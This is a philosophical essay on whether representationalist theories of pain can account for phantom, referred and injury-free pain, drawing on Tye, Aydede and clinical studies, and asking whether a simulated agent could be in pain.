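# Pain that represents missing, unharmed or virtual body parts: what representationalist theories imply

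## What it means to say that pain represents bodily damage

Representationalists in the philosophy of mind think that a pain represents bodily damage, meaning that the experience is about damage to some part of the body, much as a visual experience is about the scene before the eyes. Strong representationalists also think that the way a pain feels is identical to what it represents.

A year after her left foot is amputated, a woman feels a cramp in it. In a second case, a simulated rock crushes the foot of an agent whose only body is a computer simulation. The agent enters an internal state that registers the crushed foot and causes the agent to pull its leg free. Almost nobody doubts that the woman is in pain. Representationalists explain her pain by saying that she represents damage that is not there. The question is whether this explanation also commits them to saying that the agent is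 in pain.

### Content and feel

The meaning of "represents" is easiest to explain with vision. Suppose someone looks at a wall and sees a blue circle on it. Philosophers call what it is like for her to have this experience its phenomenal character. It also seems to her that something round and blue is in front of her. The way things seem to her is the experience's representational content. This content gives the experience accuracy conditions, so it is accurate if a round blue thing is there and inaccurate if not. If a drug gave her an exactly similar experience in front of a bare wall, that experience would have the same content but be inaccurate. Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, a survey of the theories at issue here, compare such cases with a belief about Santa Claus, which is about someone even though there is no such person.

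It is less obvious that pains have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pain* describes two conflicting tendencies in ordinary talk about pain. People locate pains in their hands and teeth, and they nurse a painful hand as if they had perceived something wrong with it. Yet they do not equate the pain with the injury. A wound under complete anaesthetic causes no pain, and someone can have terrible pain in a leg that has nothing wrong with it.

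Medicine defines pain as an experience. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose earlier definition the World Health Organization adopted, revised its wording in 2020. It now describes pain as an unpleasant experience, both sensory and emotional, that is "associated with, or resembling that associated with, actual or potential tissue damage". The IASP task force meant the word "resembling" to include patients who have pain without underlying damage. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, point out that a compressed nerve root in the back can produce pain in an undamaged foot, and that amputees have pain where there is no limb. They also cite "nociplastic" pain, for which doctors find no clear evidence of either tissue damage or nerve disease. An earlier draft described pain as "typically caused by" tissue injury, or as resembling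 an experience with that cause. It drew 808 responses from 46 countries, with 41.7% satisfied and 41.5% dissatisfied. Many respondents wanted less emphasis on injury, and the task force went back to "associated with", which does not imply direct cause and effect.

In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, who co-authored the 2020 report, Weisman and Quintner object that the definition ties pain to tissue damage and then allows pain without it. They would make pain depend on nociception, which they redefine as the activation of a neuronal apparatus capable of responding to harmful stimuli. An amputee could presumably still meet that condition, but an agent without neurons could not, whatever its internal states represented. Their wording would therefore rule out pain in such an agent by definition, while the official wording leaves the question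 open. The official wording is also neutral on whether the experience represents anything.

### From perceiving damage to representing it

In the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that pains were private mental objects that exist only while someone feels them. Some placed these objects literally in the body, or even in the empty space where a limb used to be. Physicalists, who think that the mind is wholly physical, could not accept such objects. David Armstrong in 1962 and George Pitcher in 1970 proposed instead that to feel a pain in the hand is to perceive something physical in the hand, through a bodily sense akin to touch. On this view, we perceive tissue damage, which is shorthand here for injury, inflammation and irritation, as well as conditions that would lead to injury if they continued.

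For Armstrong and Pitcher, a pain is the experience by which a person perceives bodily damage, not the damage itself. If there is no damage, the experience is mistaken, but it is still a pain. Later representationalists adopted this account of the amputee's cramp.

Philosophers who explained perception as the acquiring of beliefs, or of states much like beliefs, had trouble accounting for the feel of pain. Critics objected that beliefs do not have the right sort of feel. Other philosophers treated the feel as a manner of sensing, so that a person who sees a blue circle senses "bluely" and "roundly". Frank Jackson pointed out that this does not distinguish seeing a blue circle and a red square from seeing a blue square and a red circle, since in both cases the person senses bluely, roundly, redly and squarely. Likewise, a list of manners of sensing does not distinguish the experience of a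 burning hand and an aching knee from that of an aching hand and a burning knee.

In work from the 1990s onward, Gilbert Harman, Fred Dretske and Michael Tye held that the content of an experience assigns the burning to the hand and the ache to the knee. *Pain and representation* gives the traditional form of this content as roughly "there is a disturbance with such-and-such features at location L". Unlike their predecessors, these philosophers fully accept that pain has a rich phenomenal character, which they identify with its content. Dretske and Tye add that a brain state gets its content from what it correlates with or what it has the function of indicating. If this account works, it explains feeling in physical terms.

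### Tye on what pains represent

In *Another Look at Representationalism about Pain*, Tye follows Harman in saying that the word "pain" applies both to an experience and to the quality that the experience represents. A person who attends to a pain in her leg finds a quality there that she dislikes and calls "pain", so it is natural to say that her experience represents pain. The experience itself is not in the leg. On Tye's view, the quality counts as pain only insofar as it is within the content of a pain experience, so he need not equate pain with damage. A surgeon's incision in an unconscious patient is tissue damage, but no pain experience represents it, so it is not pain in either use of the word. Tye defended the view that particular pains are feelings again in *Are Pains Feelings?* (2017).

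Tye takes tissue damage to be the obvious candidate for what pains represent, because pain experiences normally track it. Introspection does not tell us which quality pains represent, and he calls his answer an empirical hypothesis. He then matches kinds of pain with kinds of damage. A twinge represents slight, brief damage, and a throbbing pain represents a rapidly pulsing disorder. A stabbing pain represents sudden damage that fills a region shaped like something pointed, such as a dagger, although the sufferer need not have the concept of a dagger. An ache represents damage that builds up and slowly fades, deep in the body, in a volume without sharp edges. This is why people have more trouble putting a finger on an ache than on the site of a pinprick. A racking pain represents the stretching of muscles or other internal parts, and the cramp in the missing foot would presumably have similar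 content. Tye also counts the unpleasantness of pain as part of its content.

### The argument from transparency

Tye identifies feel with content mainly because of what people notice when they attend to their experiences. In Harman's original example, Eloise looks at a tree and notices the green of the leaves and the brown of the trunk. If she tries to attend to her experience instead, she finds the same green and brown, and they still seem to belong to the tree. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience.

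Tye gives the example of a throbbing finger. A person who attends to the pain attends to the finger, not to her head, where the experience is if it is anywhere. The quality she wants to be rid of seems to be in the finger. All this holds even when the finger is a phantom. When the throbbing gives way to a sting, the phenomenal character of the experience also changes. Tye thinks it could not stay the same while the quality changed, and he asks what could explain this connection.

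The phenomenal character cannot be a quality of the phantom finger, because there is no such finger to have qualities. Tye concludes that the best remaining explanation is that the phenomenal character is a representational content that includes the quality. A content can include a quality that nothing present has, just as the drugged woman's experience included blue when she faced a bare wall. The phantom limb is therefore a premise in the argument for strong representationalism, as well as a case the theory has to accommodate.

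Several philosophers doubt the argument's starting observation. Stephen Leeds holds that the qualities of a toothache seem to belong to a point in a "somatic field" rather than to the tooth. Tye answers that when a dentist asks where the pain is, the patient directs him to the tooth. Bourget and Mendelovici report that Amy Kind and Brian Loar raise a different doubt, because they think people can, with some effort, become aware of qualitative features of the experience itself.

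Tye's argument also depends on an explicit assumption that pain experiences do not involve a massive error. The error would be to place in the finger a hurtful quality that really belongs to the experience. Tye doubts that the quality could even conceivably belong to the experience, since a stabbing pain seems to fill a dagger-shaped region, and he does not see how a quality spread through space could belong to something with no extension. That is a poor reply to a physicalist, who holds that the experience is a brain event and does take up space. The dentist's question shows only that a toothache has a felt location. In *Is Pain Representational?*, Aydede (2023) grants that pain experiences carry information about where in the body they are felt but denies, for reasons that depend on how people talk about pain, that they attribute any sensible quality to that place. The fact that attention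 goes to the finger does not show whether he or Tye is right.

### Which contents are felt

Content alone does not suffice for phenomenal character, since a person can think about red without having the experience of seeing it, and early stages of visual processing can represent red without her being aware of anything. Tye therefore requires the content that constitutes a feeling to be poised, nonconceptual and abstract. Content is poised if it is available to directly affect the subject's desires, such as the desire to get away from the source of harm. It is nonconceptual if it differs in kind from the content of a belief, so that a creature can have it without any concept of damage, much as a column of mercury tracks temperature regardless of how anyone conceives of temperature.

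Content is abstract when no particular object is part of it. For example, a notice that the tenant of flat six owes rent makes sense even if flat six has no tenant, because it specifies a role that nobody has to fill. On Tye's view, the content that constitutes a pain in the leg is similarly general. It concerns a certain kind of damage at a certain place in the body, and the leg itself is not part of it.

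Tye argues that a person without a leg can have a pain that feels exactly like the pain of someone whose leg is present. If phenomenal character is content, the two pains have the same content. Since one of the two people has no leg, the leg cannot be part of that content for either of them. The argument uses strong representationalism as a premise, so it gives that view no independent support. It applies to strong representationalists who accept that phantom pains can feel like ordinary ones. It requires only the content that makes up the feeling to be general, so it does not exclude particular body parts everywhere. When Tye states what would make a pain in an existing fingertip accurate, for example, he mentions that fingertip.

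The agent with the crushed foot has no foot of flesh, but neither does the amputee. Because the content of pain is abstract, this lack does not show that the agent's state has the wrong content. But the content does include the kind of damage. If the agent's state represents a change in a simulated object, and that change is neither tissue damage nor relevantly like it, then the agent does not represent what the amputee represents.

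### Strong and weak representationalism

Philosophers disagree about how much of a pain its representational content can explain. In 1982, Colin McGinn denied that pains have any such content. Ned Block accepted that pains have content about bodily location, but said that this content, which other bodily sensations share, has nothing to do with what is distinctive about how pain feels. David Chalmers, as Tye reads him, accepted that pains may represent tissue damage but denied that this captures how they feel. Barry Maund, in *Michael Tye on pain and representational content* (2005), holds that pains are apt to represent when the subject attends to them, but that they do not represent essentially.

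Weak representationalism is the claim that experiences are essentially representational, which leaves open whether something else contributes to how they feel. Strong representationalism identifies the phenomenal character of a pain with its content, provided that the content meets conditions like Tye's. As Aydede points out, this requires every aspect of a pain that the subject can notice in feeling it to be an aspect of what the pain represents. On an intermediate thesis, any two experiences with the same content must feel the same. This thesis is of little help with the agent, because it compares experiences with one another, and whether the agent has any experience is in dispute.

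A weak representationalist can agree with Tye that the amputee's cramp misrepresents her body, but add that it hurts partly because of some further feature of the experience, perhaps one that depends on the brain. On this view, the agent might correctly represent the damage to its foot and feel nothing, because it lacks that further feature. A strong representationalist has to say that the agent is in pain unless its state differs in content from the amputee's or doesn't have that content in the way Tye requires.

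## Phantom, referred and hallucinated pain as misrepresentation

A pain can misrepresent the body because the part that hurts is missing, because the damage is somewhere else, or because there is no damage at all. In *Another Look at Representationalism about Pain*, Tye argues that someone who feels pain in a missing right leg hallucinates a right leg. He says that someone who feels pain in a healthy left arm because of heart trouble has an illusion about the arm. His evidence is that, if nobody told her about her heart, she would be inclined to nurse the arm, rub it and believe that something was wrong with it.

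| Case | Body part that hurts | Damage there | Disturbance elsewhere | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom pain | Missing | None | Perhaps in the stump, spinal cord or brain | Hallucination of the limb |
| Referred pain | Present | None | Yes, for example in the heart | Illusion about the healthy part |
| Hallucinated pain | Present | None | None of the relevant kind | Illusion about the healthy part, hallucination of the damage |

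The last row applies Tye's approach to pain with no relevant damage anywhere. Tye chooses labels according to the body part, but one could also choose them according to the damage. In the heart case, the arm is real but undamaged, so one could equally say that the patient hallucinates damage.

### Phantom pain

Scientific American's *Phantom Limbs* recounts an 1866 short story by the American neurologist S. Weir Mitchell, in which a soldier wakes with a sharp cramp in his left calf. He asks an attendant to rub it because he does not know that surgeons have removed both his legs. One would expect him to ask this if the cramp represents something wrong in the calf.

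Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain in people with amputations*, pooled 39 data sets covering 12,738 people and estimated that 64% of amputees have phantom limb pain. The separate estimates ranged from below 30% to 85.6%, and almost all of this spread came from differences between the studies rather than from chance. None of the 39 used an instrument of proven validity. Only four studies had a low overall risk of bias, though these gave nearly the same figure, 63%. Among later surveys, *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, a telephone survey by the same group in South Africa, found 71.7%, and *Pain After Lower Limb Amputations* found 58.3% among 360 people in a Heidelberg registry.

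Tye's word "hallucinates" suggests that the sufferer feels a leg as well as a pain, which may not always be so. *The German adaptation of the Amputee Body Image Scale* uses figures from a survey of 191 people who had lost all or part of a leg to illustrate that phantom pain can occur without a clear image of a phantom. In the survey, 53.9% reported phantom pain over three months and 53.4% reported awareness of a phantom limb. The difference amounts to one person, and the totals do not show how many others had the pain without the limb. If the paper's interpretation is right, Tye should say that the sufferer hallucinates damage at a certain place and need not feel a whole leg around it. He holds that pains represent damage at a location within a "body space", which a constantly updated bodily feeling represents. That representation would then have to include a foot that the sufferer is not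 otherwise aware of.

Scientists disagree about what causes phantom pain. For about two decades the dominant theory, maladaptive plasticity, put the cause in the brain. According to this theory, the cortical area that served a lost hand stops receiving input from it, and neighbouring parts of the brain's body map, such as the area for the lips, expand into it. The mismatch between the new signals and the area's old role then produces pain felt in the missing hand. Ramachandran and Hirstein (1998), in *The perception of phantom limbs*, reviewed evidence from primates that the cortical map of the body changes after amputation.

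*Rethinking the role of the brain in driving phantom pain*, an IASP article by the neuroscientist Tamar Makin, describes a test of this theory with 17 arm amputees and 21 controls. The amputees' lip area had shifted towards the hand area, but by only 8 mm on average, and the two areas lay about 60 mm apart in the controls. Makin and her colleagues found no statistical relationship between the size of the shift and the amount of pain, though she warns against reading much into this null result. Her earlier work also counts against the theory. It showed that the hand's area persists after amputation, and the amputees with the worst pain seemed to have the best-preserved hand areas. A representationalist might welcome that finding, since a preserved hand area is a plausible place for the brain to represent a missing hand. But it is only a correlation, and years of pain might have preserved the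 area.

Other explanations start with the nerves that the surgeon cut. A severed nerve can form a neuroma, a tangle of regrowing fibres. *Prevalence of residual limb pain and neuromas after upper extremity amputation* (List, Klieverik and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of people who had lost all or part of an arm, and estimated that 22% had symptomatic neuromas and 58% had pain in the stump. *Disclaiming Anti-Representationalism about Pain* (Campos and De Luca-Noronha, 2026) describes a related account in which the cut fibres form atypical connections with neurons in the spinal cord, and some of those neurons begin to transmit pain signals.

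Stump pain and phantom pain tend to occur together. Wilkins, McGrath and colleagues (1998), in *Phantom limb sensations and phantom limb pain in child and adolescent amputees*, found that 88% of the young people with phantom pain also had stump pain. This fits an origin in the nerves, although an oversensitive brain could produce both pains. For 35.3%, the phantom pain resembled their pain before the operation, and cut nerves alone would not explain that resemblance. The known risk factors also explain little of the variance in phantom pain. Diers, Krumm and colleagues found that clinical and demographic variables explained about 11% of it, and perceptual variables, such as the intensity of other phantom sensations, about 17%.

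The dispute affects what kind of mistake a phantom pain is. If a neuroma in the stump causes the woman's cramp, her body is damaged a short distance from where she feels the cramp, and her pain resembles a referred pain. If the cause is in her brain, there may be no injured tissue anywhere. Tye can keep his diagnosis in both cases. On his view, the content of a pain depends on what pains of that kind normally track, so a cramp caused by a neuroma can still represent damage in a foot.

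### People born without the limb

Some people born without all or part of a limb feel the missing part. Their phantoms can't be memories of a lost limb, as an amputee's might be. The physiologist Gabriel Valentin made this point in 1836, when he described four people, each born with one incomplete arm or hand, who felt the missing parts. Scientists overlooked his work for more than a century. Hilti and Brugger (2009), in *Incarnation and animation*, trace the contrary belief, that phantoms occur only after amputation, largely to a remark that the neurologist Arnold Pick made in 1915 without citing any observations.

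Hilti and Brugger count 60 published cases of such congenital phantoms and give an average incidence of 16.1%, leaving out seven reports of single patients. Without those seven, however, the figures in their table add up to 53 phantoms among 372 people, or about 14%. The printed percentage matches 60 divided by 372, so it seems to include the seven patients in the numerator but not the denominator. Either way, most people born without a limb report no phantom.

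Researchers have worried that the reports are products of suggestion, especially when they come from children who have been asked leading questions, and some have looked for ways to check. Valentin pressed on nerves in the stump until his subjects felt tingling. They felt it in the phantom fingers that those nerves would have supplied, though a layperson would not know which nerves supply which fingers. Hilti and Brugger describe a woman born without forearms who said she sometimes folded her phantom arms. When they asked her to fold them the other way round, she at once looked uncomfortable and said it felt extremely awkward, as it does for most people with arms.

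Brain stimulation gives more ambiguous evidence. *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* reports on four people born without a limb who had no phantoms. Magnetic pulses over the motor cortex made their stump muscles contract but did not make them feel a phantom move. Brugger and colleagues had earlier found that such pulses made a person with vivid phantoms of two hands that had never developed feel movement in them. That person often felt the movement long after the pulse, and never as a twitch, so the later paper suggests that it has a different basis from the movements amputees feel.

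Most of this evidence concerns a felt limb rather than a painful one. In 1914 a doctor named Sohn described a 19-year-old woman, born without a left forearm and hand, who complained of pain in the missing fingers. He attributed it to wish-fulfilment, but Hilti and Brugger reasonably question why anyone would wish for a painful hand. In the survey by Wilkins and colleagues, two of the 27 young people born without a limb felt a phantom and one had phantom pain. *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees* (Diers, Schredl and colleagues, 2025) found no phantom pain among 50 adults born without a limb who had not had corrective surgery on it. The sample included only people who remember their dreams, but there is no obvious reason why this would hide phantom pain. *Prevalence of phantom phenomena in congenital and early-life amputees* (Diers, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023)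 also found that phantom pain was uncommon in 99 people born without a limb. Some people therefore probably feel limbs they never had, but only a handful of reports describe pain in such limbs.

Discover's *Can a limb that never existed become a phantom limb* describes a case that Paul McGeoch and V. S. Ramachandran reported. Their patient, R.N., was born with a deformed right hand that had no index finger. She lost the hand after a car crash at 18, and at 57 she felt pain in a phantom hand with all five fingers. If her report is accurate, her experience represents the painful hand as having a finger that never existed. The British Psychological Society notes that the researchers took her account on trust, though they thought it unlikely that she had made it up.

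McGeoch and Ramachandran infer that people have an innate template of the body. *A critical review of congenital phantom limb cases* (2006) proposes instead that people learn their body image from experience before and after birth. Hilti and Brugger add that even an innate body image need not be genetic, since a foetus moves a lot and may sense its own movements.

Even one genuine pain in a limb that never existed would show that a person can have this kind of pain without any past damage to the limb. Representationalists would then have to explain its content by something other than her own past injuries. The low rates of such pain are more relevant to the causes of phantom pain. Adult amputees have both cut nerves and memories of the limb, and people born without it usually have neither, so comparing these groups cannot separate the two causes. People who lost a limb in infancy are more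 informative because they do have cut nerves. In the 2025 study, phantom pain affected only 2 of the 35 people who had lost a limb by the age of two, compared with 11 of the 38 who lost it at five or six and two thirds of those who lost it as adults. Cut nerves are evidently not enough to cause phantom pain, at least when the nervous system is young enough to adapt.

### Referred pain

A heart attack can cause pain in the left arm, jaw or teeth, and kidney damage can cause pain in a leg. Campos and De Luca-Noronha outline the usual explanation, the convergence-projection theory. Some of the neurons in the spinal cord and brainstem that relay signals towards the brain receive input from more than one nerve. If fibres from the heart and the left arm converge on the same relay neurons, the brain receives much the same signal whether the damage is in the heart or the arm. Campos and De Luca-Noronha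 compare this to crossed telephone lines.

Convergence alone does not explain why the patient feels the pain in her arm rather than her heart. Presumably signals along this route come from the arm far more often over a lifetime. If so, a theorist like Tye has a reason to say that the resulting state represents damage to the arm, because that is what it normally tracks, and that it misrepresents the arm during the heart attack.

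Campos and De Luca-Noronha think that the patient's pain correctly represents the existence of damage and gets only the location wrong. On Tye's account, the pain is about the arm and represents something false about it. To support their view, Campos and De Luca-Noronha treat the felt location as part of how the pain presents its content rather than as part of the content itself, which is only that some bodily condition has passed a threshold of threat.

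A strong representationalist cannot accept this, because a pain in the arm feels different from a similar pain in the chest, and if feel is identical to content, the two pains must differ in content. Campos and De Luca-Noronha say they are not defending strong representationalism. They call their view weak representationalism, though it makes a more specific claim about the content of pain than weak representationalism in general does.

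Some headaches may involve a similar error. Doctors call a headache primary when they know of no underlying disease. Campos and De Luca-Noronha cite research that traced some migraines to inflammation in nerves, muscle or bone outside the brain, and some chronic headaches to irritation in the joints between the skull bones. When doctors examined 50 patients during migraine attacks, about half had a source of pain outside the skull. Campos and De Luca-Noronha concede that some primary headaches may have no such source.

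### Pain without an injury

Cases of pain with no relevant damage anywhere are harder to establish, because doctors may have missed the damage. One possible case is pain felt before an injury. According to Campos and De Luca-Noronha, a cue that warns of imminent pain can itself feel painful, even if no injury follows. They also cite an experiment by Henderson and colleagues in which people who expected worse pain reported more of it from stimuli of the same intensity. This shows that expectation can change how much a stimulus hurts, but not that it can cause pain without one.

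Pain that outlasts an injury is much better documented. Campos and De Luca-Noronha cite studies of people who still had pain after their burns had healed, and of dental patients who still had pain after X-rays showed complete healing. Patients with fibromyalgia, which causes widespread muscle pain, do not release dopamine in response to painful stimuli as healthy people do. The "nociplastic" pain that the IASP recognises also belongs in this group. All these people hallucinate damage if only injured tissue counts as relevant damage, but perhaps very few do if a malfunction of the nervous system counts too.

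### The objection that too many pains would be false

Jennifer Corns, in *The Complex Reality of Pain* (2020), objects that representational theories misclassify pains too often. As Campos and De Luca-Noronha present the argument, pain without damage is so common that if all of it were inaccurate, a large part of our pain experience would be false, which seems absurd. They do not estimate how large that part is, and the 64% figure for amputees does not help, because few people have had an amputation and the objection depends mostly on headaches and chronic pain.

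Representationalists count an inaccurate pain as a pain, so the claim that many pains are false is surprising but not absurd. It seems absurd partly because calling a pain "false" sounds like accusing the person of not really being in pain.

A more serious worry is that frequent failures make it harder to believe Tye's view that pains represent tissue damage because they normally track it. One can reply that pain works like a smoke alarm. An alarm that goes off more often for burnt toast than for fires still has the function of indicating fire, because a missed fire does much more harm than a false alarm. Campos and De Luca-Noronha similarly say that evolution favoured quick detection of threats over precise location. This reply works well for brief pains but is less convincing for a back that hurts for ten years after it has healed. That false alarm is very harmful, and anyone who gives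 the reply has to treat it as a breakdown of the system.

Campos and De Luca-Noronha reply mainly that these pains correspond to real disturbances. The amputee is right that something is wrong, because her nervous system produces pain signals as if from a limb that is no longer there. In chronic pain, brain regions that normally dampen pain work badly. These faults are also in the body, and Campos and De Luca-Noronha hold that pain represents them, though often inaccurately.

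Their evidence shows that fewer pains lack a physical cause than critics suppose. But a pain does not necessarily represent its cause, just as a smoke alarm set off by a short circuit still indicates fire. Campos and De Luca-Noronha anticipate this problem and count only disturbances that impair the protective or regulatory work of the nociceptive system, the nerves and brain areas that respond to harmful stimuli. They argue that it is useful for pain to signal a fault in this system, and compare tinnitus, which they think represents a fault in hearing. But it is at least as natural to say that a person with tinnitus hears a ringing that is not there. Tye's own test looks at the sufferer's inclinations, and by that test phantom pain concerns the limb. Mitchell's soldier wants someone to rub his calf, and none of his behaviour is directed at his brain.

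Their account has other problems. They describe pain before an injury both as an adaptation that prepares the body to act and as a disturbance that needs correcting. They write that a person with chronic pain is "not getting it wrong", but later say that such pain represents damage as still present after it has gone. One of their examples of a fault in the brain is rheumatoid arthritis, but that disease inflames the joints, so pain there would be accurate without any appeal to the brain. Even if every pain corresponds to some disturbance, many pains would still misrepresent the place that hurts. The objection therefore remains for a strong representationalist, and the smoke-alarm reply is more useful.

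### Gozzano's defence

Gozzano, in *Locating and Representing Pain*, accepts that the problem cases involve error but thinks they should not decide the theory. He begins with an ordinary case in which someone moves a finger onto the point of a knife, sees the point pierce the skin and feels pain there. Gozzano argues that if the place that hurts were only part of the experience, there would be two contact points, one seen in the world and one felt in the mind. He finds it much more reasonable to say that there is one point and that the person is aware of it in two ways.

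He explains the errors with a body map, a representation of one's own body that the brain updates as the body moves. Each part of the map normally corresponds to a part of the body, but after an amputation the map still includes the missing limb. When the amputee attends to the place that hurts, she has no real arm to attend to, so she attends to the represented arm, which plays the same role in the map as the real one did in the body. Gozzano finds support in mirror therapy, in which the patient sees a reflection of her intact limb where the missing one would be. Campos and De Luca-Noronha cite a randomised trial in which this treatment reduced phantom pain. But Makin points out that indirect and even placebo effects might explain some of the benefit of such therapies, and someone who denies that pain represents anything could also accept that mirror therapy works.

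Gozzano holds that the content of an ordinary pain includes the physical body part itself, which conflicts with Tye's claim that the content is abstract. On his view, a phantom pain has different content because the body part is missing. If Gozzano is right and the two pains can still feel the same, then how a pain feels is not identical to its content. His account may explain where pains are, but it does not help strong representationalism explain phantom pain.

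Gozzano's treatment of chronic pain is harder to accept. He suggests that some people condition themselves to expect pain in certain positions, and that chronic pains are believed rather than felt. He does not deny that these people suffer. But earlier in the same paper he grants that a person cannot be wrong about whether she feels pain, so a patient who sincerely reports that her back hurts must feel pain, not merely believe that she does. Gozzano also cites Valerie Hardcastle, who finds very little evidence that supposedly psychological pains differ from other pains. Her finding would be a better basis for his defence, since it lets him treat chronic pain as pain with an undiscovered physical cause.

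Gozzano's most direct answer to the worry about frequency is that his opponents have to accept more error than representationalists do. Representationalists have to say that people are sometimes wrong about where something is the matter with them. Gozzano thinks his opponents, who locate pain wholly in experience, have to say people are always wrong, because people constantly project onto the body something that is not there. This argument applies only to opponents who think pains attribute a quality to the body. Aydede denies that pains do this, so on his view an ordinary pain in the hand involves no mistake about the hand.

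## What a report of pain in a missing or healthy limb commits the speaker to

Aydede cites the way people report pains as his reason for denying that pains attribute a quality to the body. The woman who has lost her left foot says she feels a cramp in it, and her doctors accept this, although they know the foot is gone. If she said she saw a bruise on the foot, they would tell her she was mistaken. Tye and Aydede both want to explain why "I feel a pain in my foot" can be true of someone whose foot is missing or healthy, but they draw opposite conclusions about whether pain represents damage.

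### Pain reports and belief reports

Philosophers use two tests to tell whether a sentence describes how someone represents the world. The substitution test replaces one name with another name for the same thing and checks whether the sentence stays true. The ancients believed that Hesperus was Hesperus, but they did not believe that Hesperus was Phosphorus, although both names refer to Venus. The exportation test moves a phrase outside the description of someone's state of mind, so that it has to refer to something real. Many children believe that Santa Claus lives at the North Pole, but it does not follow that there is someone, Santa Claus, whom they believe to live there. Belief reports fail both tests, and some philosophers, including W. V. Quine, thought that the two failures always occur together.

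In *Another Look at Representationalism about Pain*, Tye argues that pain reports fail only the exportation test. Suppose Desmond feels a pain in his finger, and his finger is the body part he recently cut. Then he feels a pain in the body part he recently cut, so the substitution preserves truth. But "Desmond feels a pain in his finger" does not entail that there is a finger in which he feels a pain, because he might be an amputee. Nor does it entail that there is a pain he feels in his finger. Tye thinks that if the finger is a phantom, the only pain that exists is Desmond's experience, and he does not feel an experience in his finger.

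Tye concludes that pains are representations, and asks what else could explain the failure of exportation. Because substitution succeeds, he also concludes that the content of pain differs in kind from that of belief, which is part of what he means by calling pain's content nonconceptual.

However, exportation can also fail where nothing represents anything. "The car is missing its left mirror" can be true after someone has ground the mirror to powder, so it does not entail that there is a mirror which the car is missing. Yet the car does not represent a mirror. We would expect exportation to fail if pains are representations, but its failure does not prove that they are.

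Substitution is also less safe than Tye thinks. Suppose the surgeon who removed Desmond's finger keeps it in a jar. Desmond feels a pain in his left index finger, and his left index finger is the thing in the jar, but it is at least odd to say that he feels a pain in the thing in the jar. If substitution fails here, pain reports resemble belief reports in the cases that interest Tye. He would then have to rely on his other reason for calling the content nonconceptual, which is that people feel pain whatever concepts they have.

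Both tests assume that the amputee's report is strictly true. Aydede (2009), in *Is Feeling Pain the Perception of Something?*, says he asked people over a couple of years whether someone can truly report a pain in the back of her hand if she has no hand. Few had a firm opinion either way. The woman with the cramp could avoid the issue by saying it feels as if her foot were cramping, and she would be in just as much pain. It is much more certain that she is in pain than that her report of a pain in her foot is literally true.

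### The pain in the fingertip

If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a drawer, the coin is in the drawer. But if someone with a pain in her fingertip puts the fingertip in her mouth, it does not follow that she has a pain in her mouth. Ned Block, who raised this puzzle in 1983, concluded that "in" does not have its usual spatial meaning when applied to pains. Some philosophers have suggested that "a pain in the leg" means a pain caused by damage to the leg. Tye objects that one should not give a word an extra meaning unless nothing else works.

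Tye originally compared the puzzle to sentences about what people want. Someone can want to be in City Hall, which is in the ghetto, without wanting to be in the ghetto. Noordhof (2001), in *In pain*, replies that the cases are different. The place where she wants to be is in the ghetto, and she just doesn't think of it that way. But if she felt a pain in her mouth when the only damage was in the finger she was sucking, her pain would be inaccurate. So a pain in the mouth and a pain in a finger that is in the mouth differ in what would make them accurate, not merely in how she thinks of the place.

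Noordhof offers a simpler comparison. A hole in a shoe is not a hole in the box that holds the shoe, because "in" here helps to describe the state of the shoe. In the same way, "a pain in the finger" describes a bad state of the finger, so there is no pain in the mouth when the finger is placed there. This use of "in" is not peculiar to pains or even to minds.

Tye replies that "I feel a pain in my fingertip" can be true of someone who has lost both hands and so has no fingertip that could be in any state. He compares the report to one about visual experience. If someone seems to see a triangle inside a circle, and the circle is in fact inside a larger square, it does not follow that she seems to see a triangle inside a larger square. Tye adds that even when the finger exists and is in the mouth, it does not follow that the pain is in the mouth, because "in" has two ordinary spatial meanings.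 A car is in a garage because the walls enclose it, but a ring is in a nose because part of it passes through the flesh. The fingertip is in the mouth the way a car is in a garage, whereas an accurate pain in the mouth would require damage in the tissue of the mouth.

In *More in pain …* (2002), Noordhof says that he never rejected representationalism, so phantom limbs are beside the point. He adds four inferences that fail in the same way, about a flaw in a diamond in a box, a tremor in a hand in a pocket, a fault in a computer in an office, and poisonous gas in a spacecraft in the earth's atmosphere. Tye answers that his two meanings of "in" cover all four. The gas is the hardest case for him, and he has to treat the atmosphere as a sort of wall around the spacecraft, so that the gas is in the space it surrounds but not mixed into the air.

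Both explanations work for a finger that exists, and neither requires pain to represent anything. Tye's two meanings of "in" would explain the cases of rings and cars equally well. Noordhof is therefore right that the fingertip puzzle does not support representationalism.

Noordhof's remark about states cannot explain phantom pain by itself, because a missing foot is not in any state. But he also says that a pain in the finger is accurate only if a disordered state of the finger causes it. By the same condition, the amputee's cramp is inaccurate because no state of a foot causes it. Noordhof can therefore explain the phantom case as well as Tye does, and in much the same way. Both explanations need the idea that her experience has accuracy conditions that are not met, and the example of the hole in the shoe does not provide that idea.

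### Seeming to be in pain

If it seems to someone that she is in pain, then she is in pain. Perception, by contrast, always allows a difference between appearance and reality, as when a straight stick looks bent because it is half under water. Several philosophers have therefore concluded that pain cannot be a kind of perception. Park (2017), in *Pain, Perception, and the Appearance-Reality Distinction*, cites Block, Bennett and Hacker for this objection.

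Park grants that seeming to be in pain is enough for being in pain, at least after careful consideration, and Gozzano grants it too. But Park thinks the critics make a category mistake by comparing the pain with the stick instead of with the visual experience of the stick. A visual experience also has no gap between how it seems and how it is. The counterpart of the stick is the body part, which can feel damaged when it is intact.

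Park's answer succeeds, but it makes ordinary talk about pain more puzzling. If a pain corresponds to the visual experience of a stick in a pond rather than to the stick itself, it is strange that people locate the pain in the foot, since nobody says that the visual experience is in the pond.

### Aydede's argument from withdrawn reports

Aydede starts from this difference in how people talk. He compares "I see a dark discoloration on the back of my hand" with "I feel a jabbing pain in the back of my hand", and argues roughly as follows:

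1. When people report that they perceive something, their report is normally false if the thing is not there. Someone who learns that she hallucinated the discoloration takes back her claim to have seen it.
2. Someone who learns that her hand is healthy does not take back her claim to feel a pain in it, and she is right not to.
3. The way people report perception reflects what perception requires, which is contact with something outside the perceiver's mind.
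4. So feeling a pain in the hand is not perceiving a condition of the hand.

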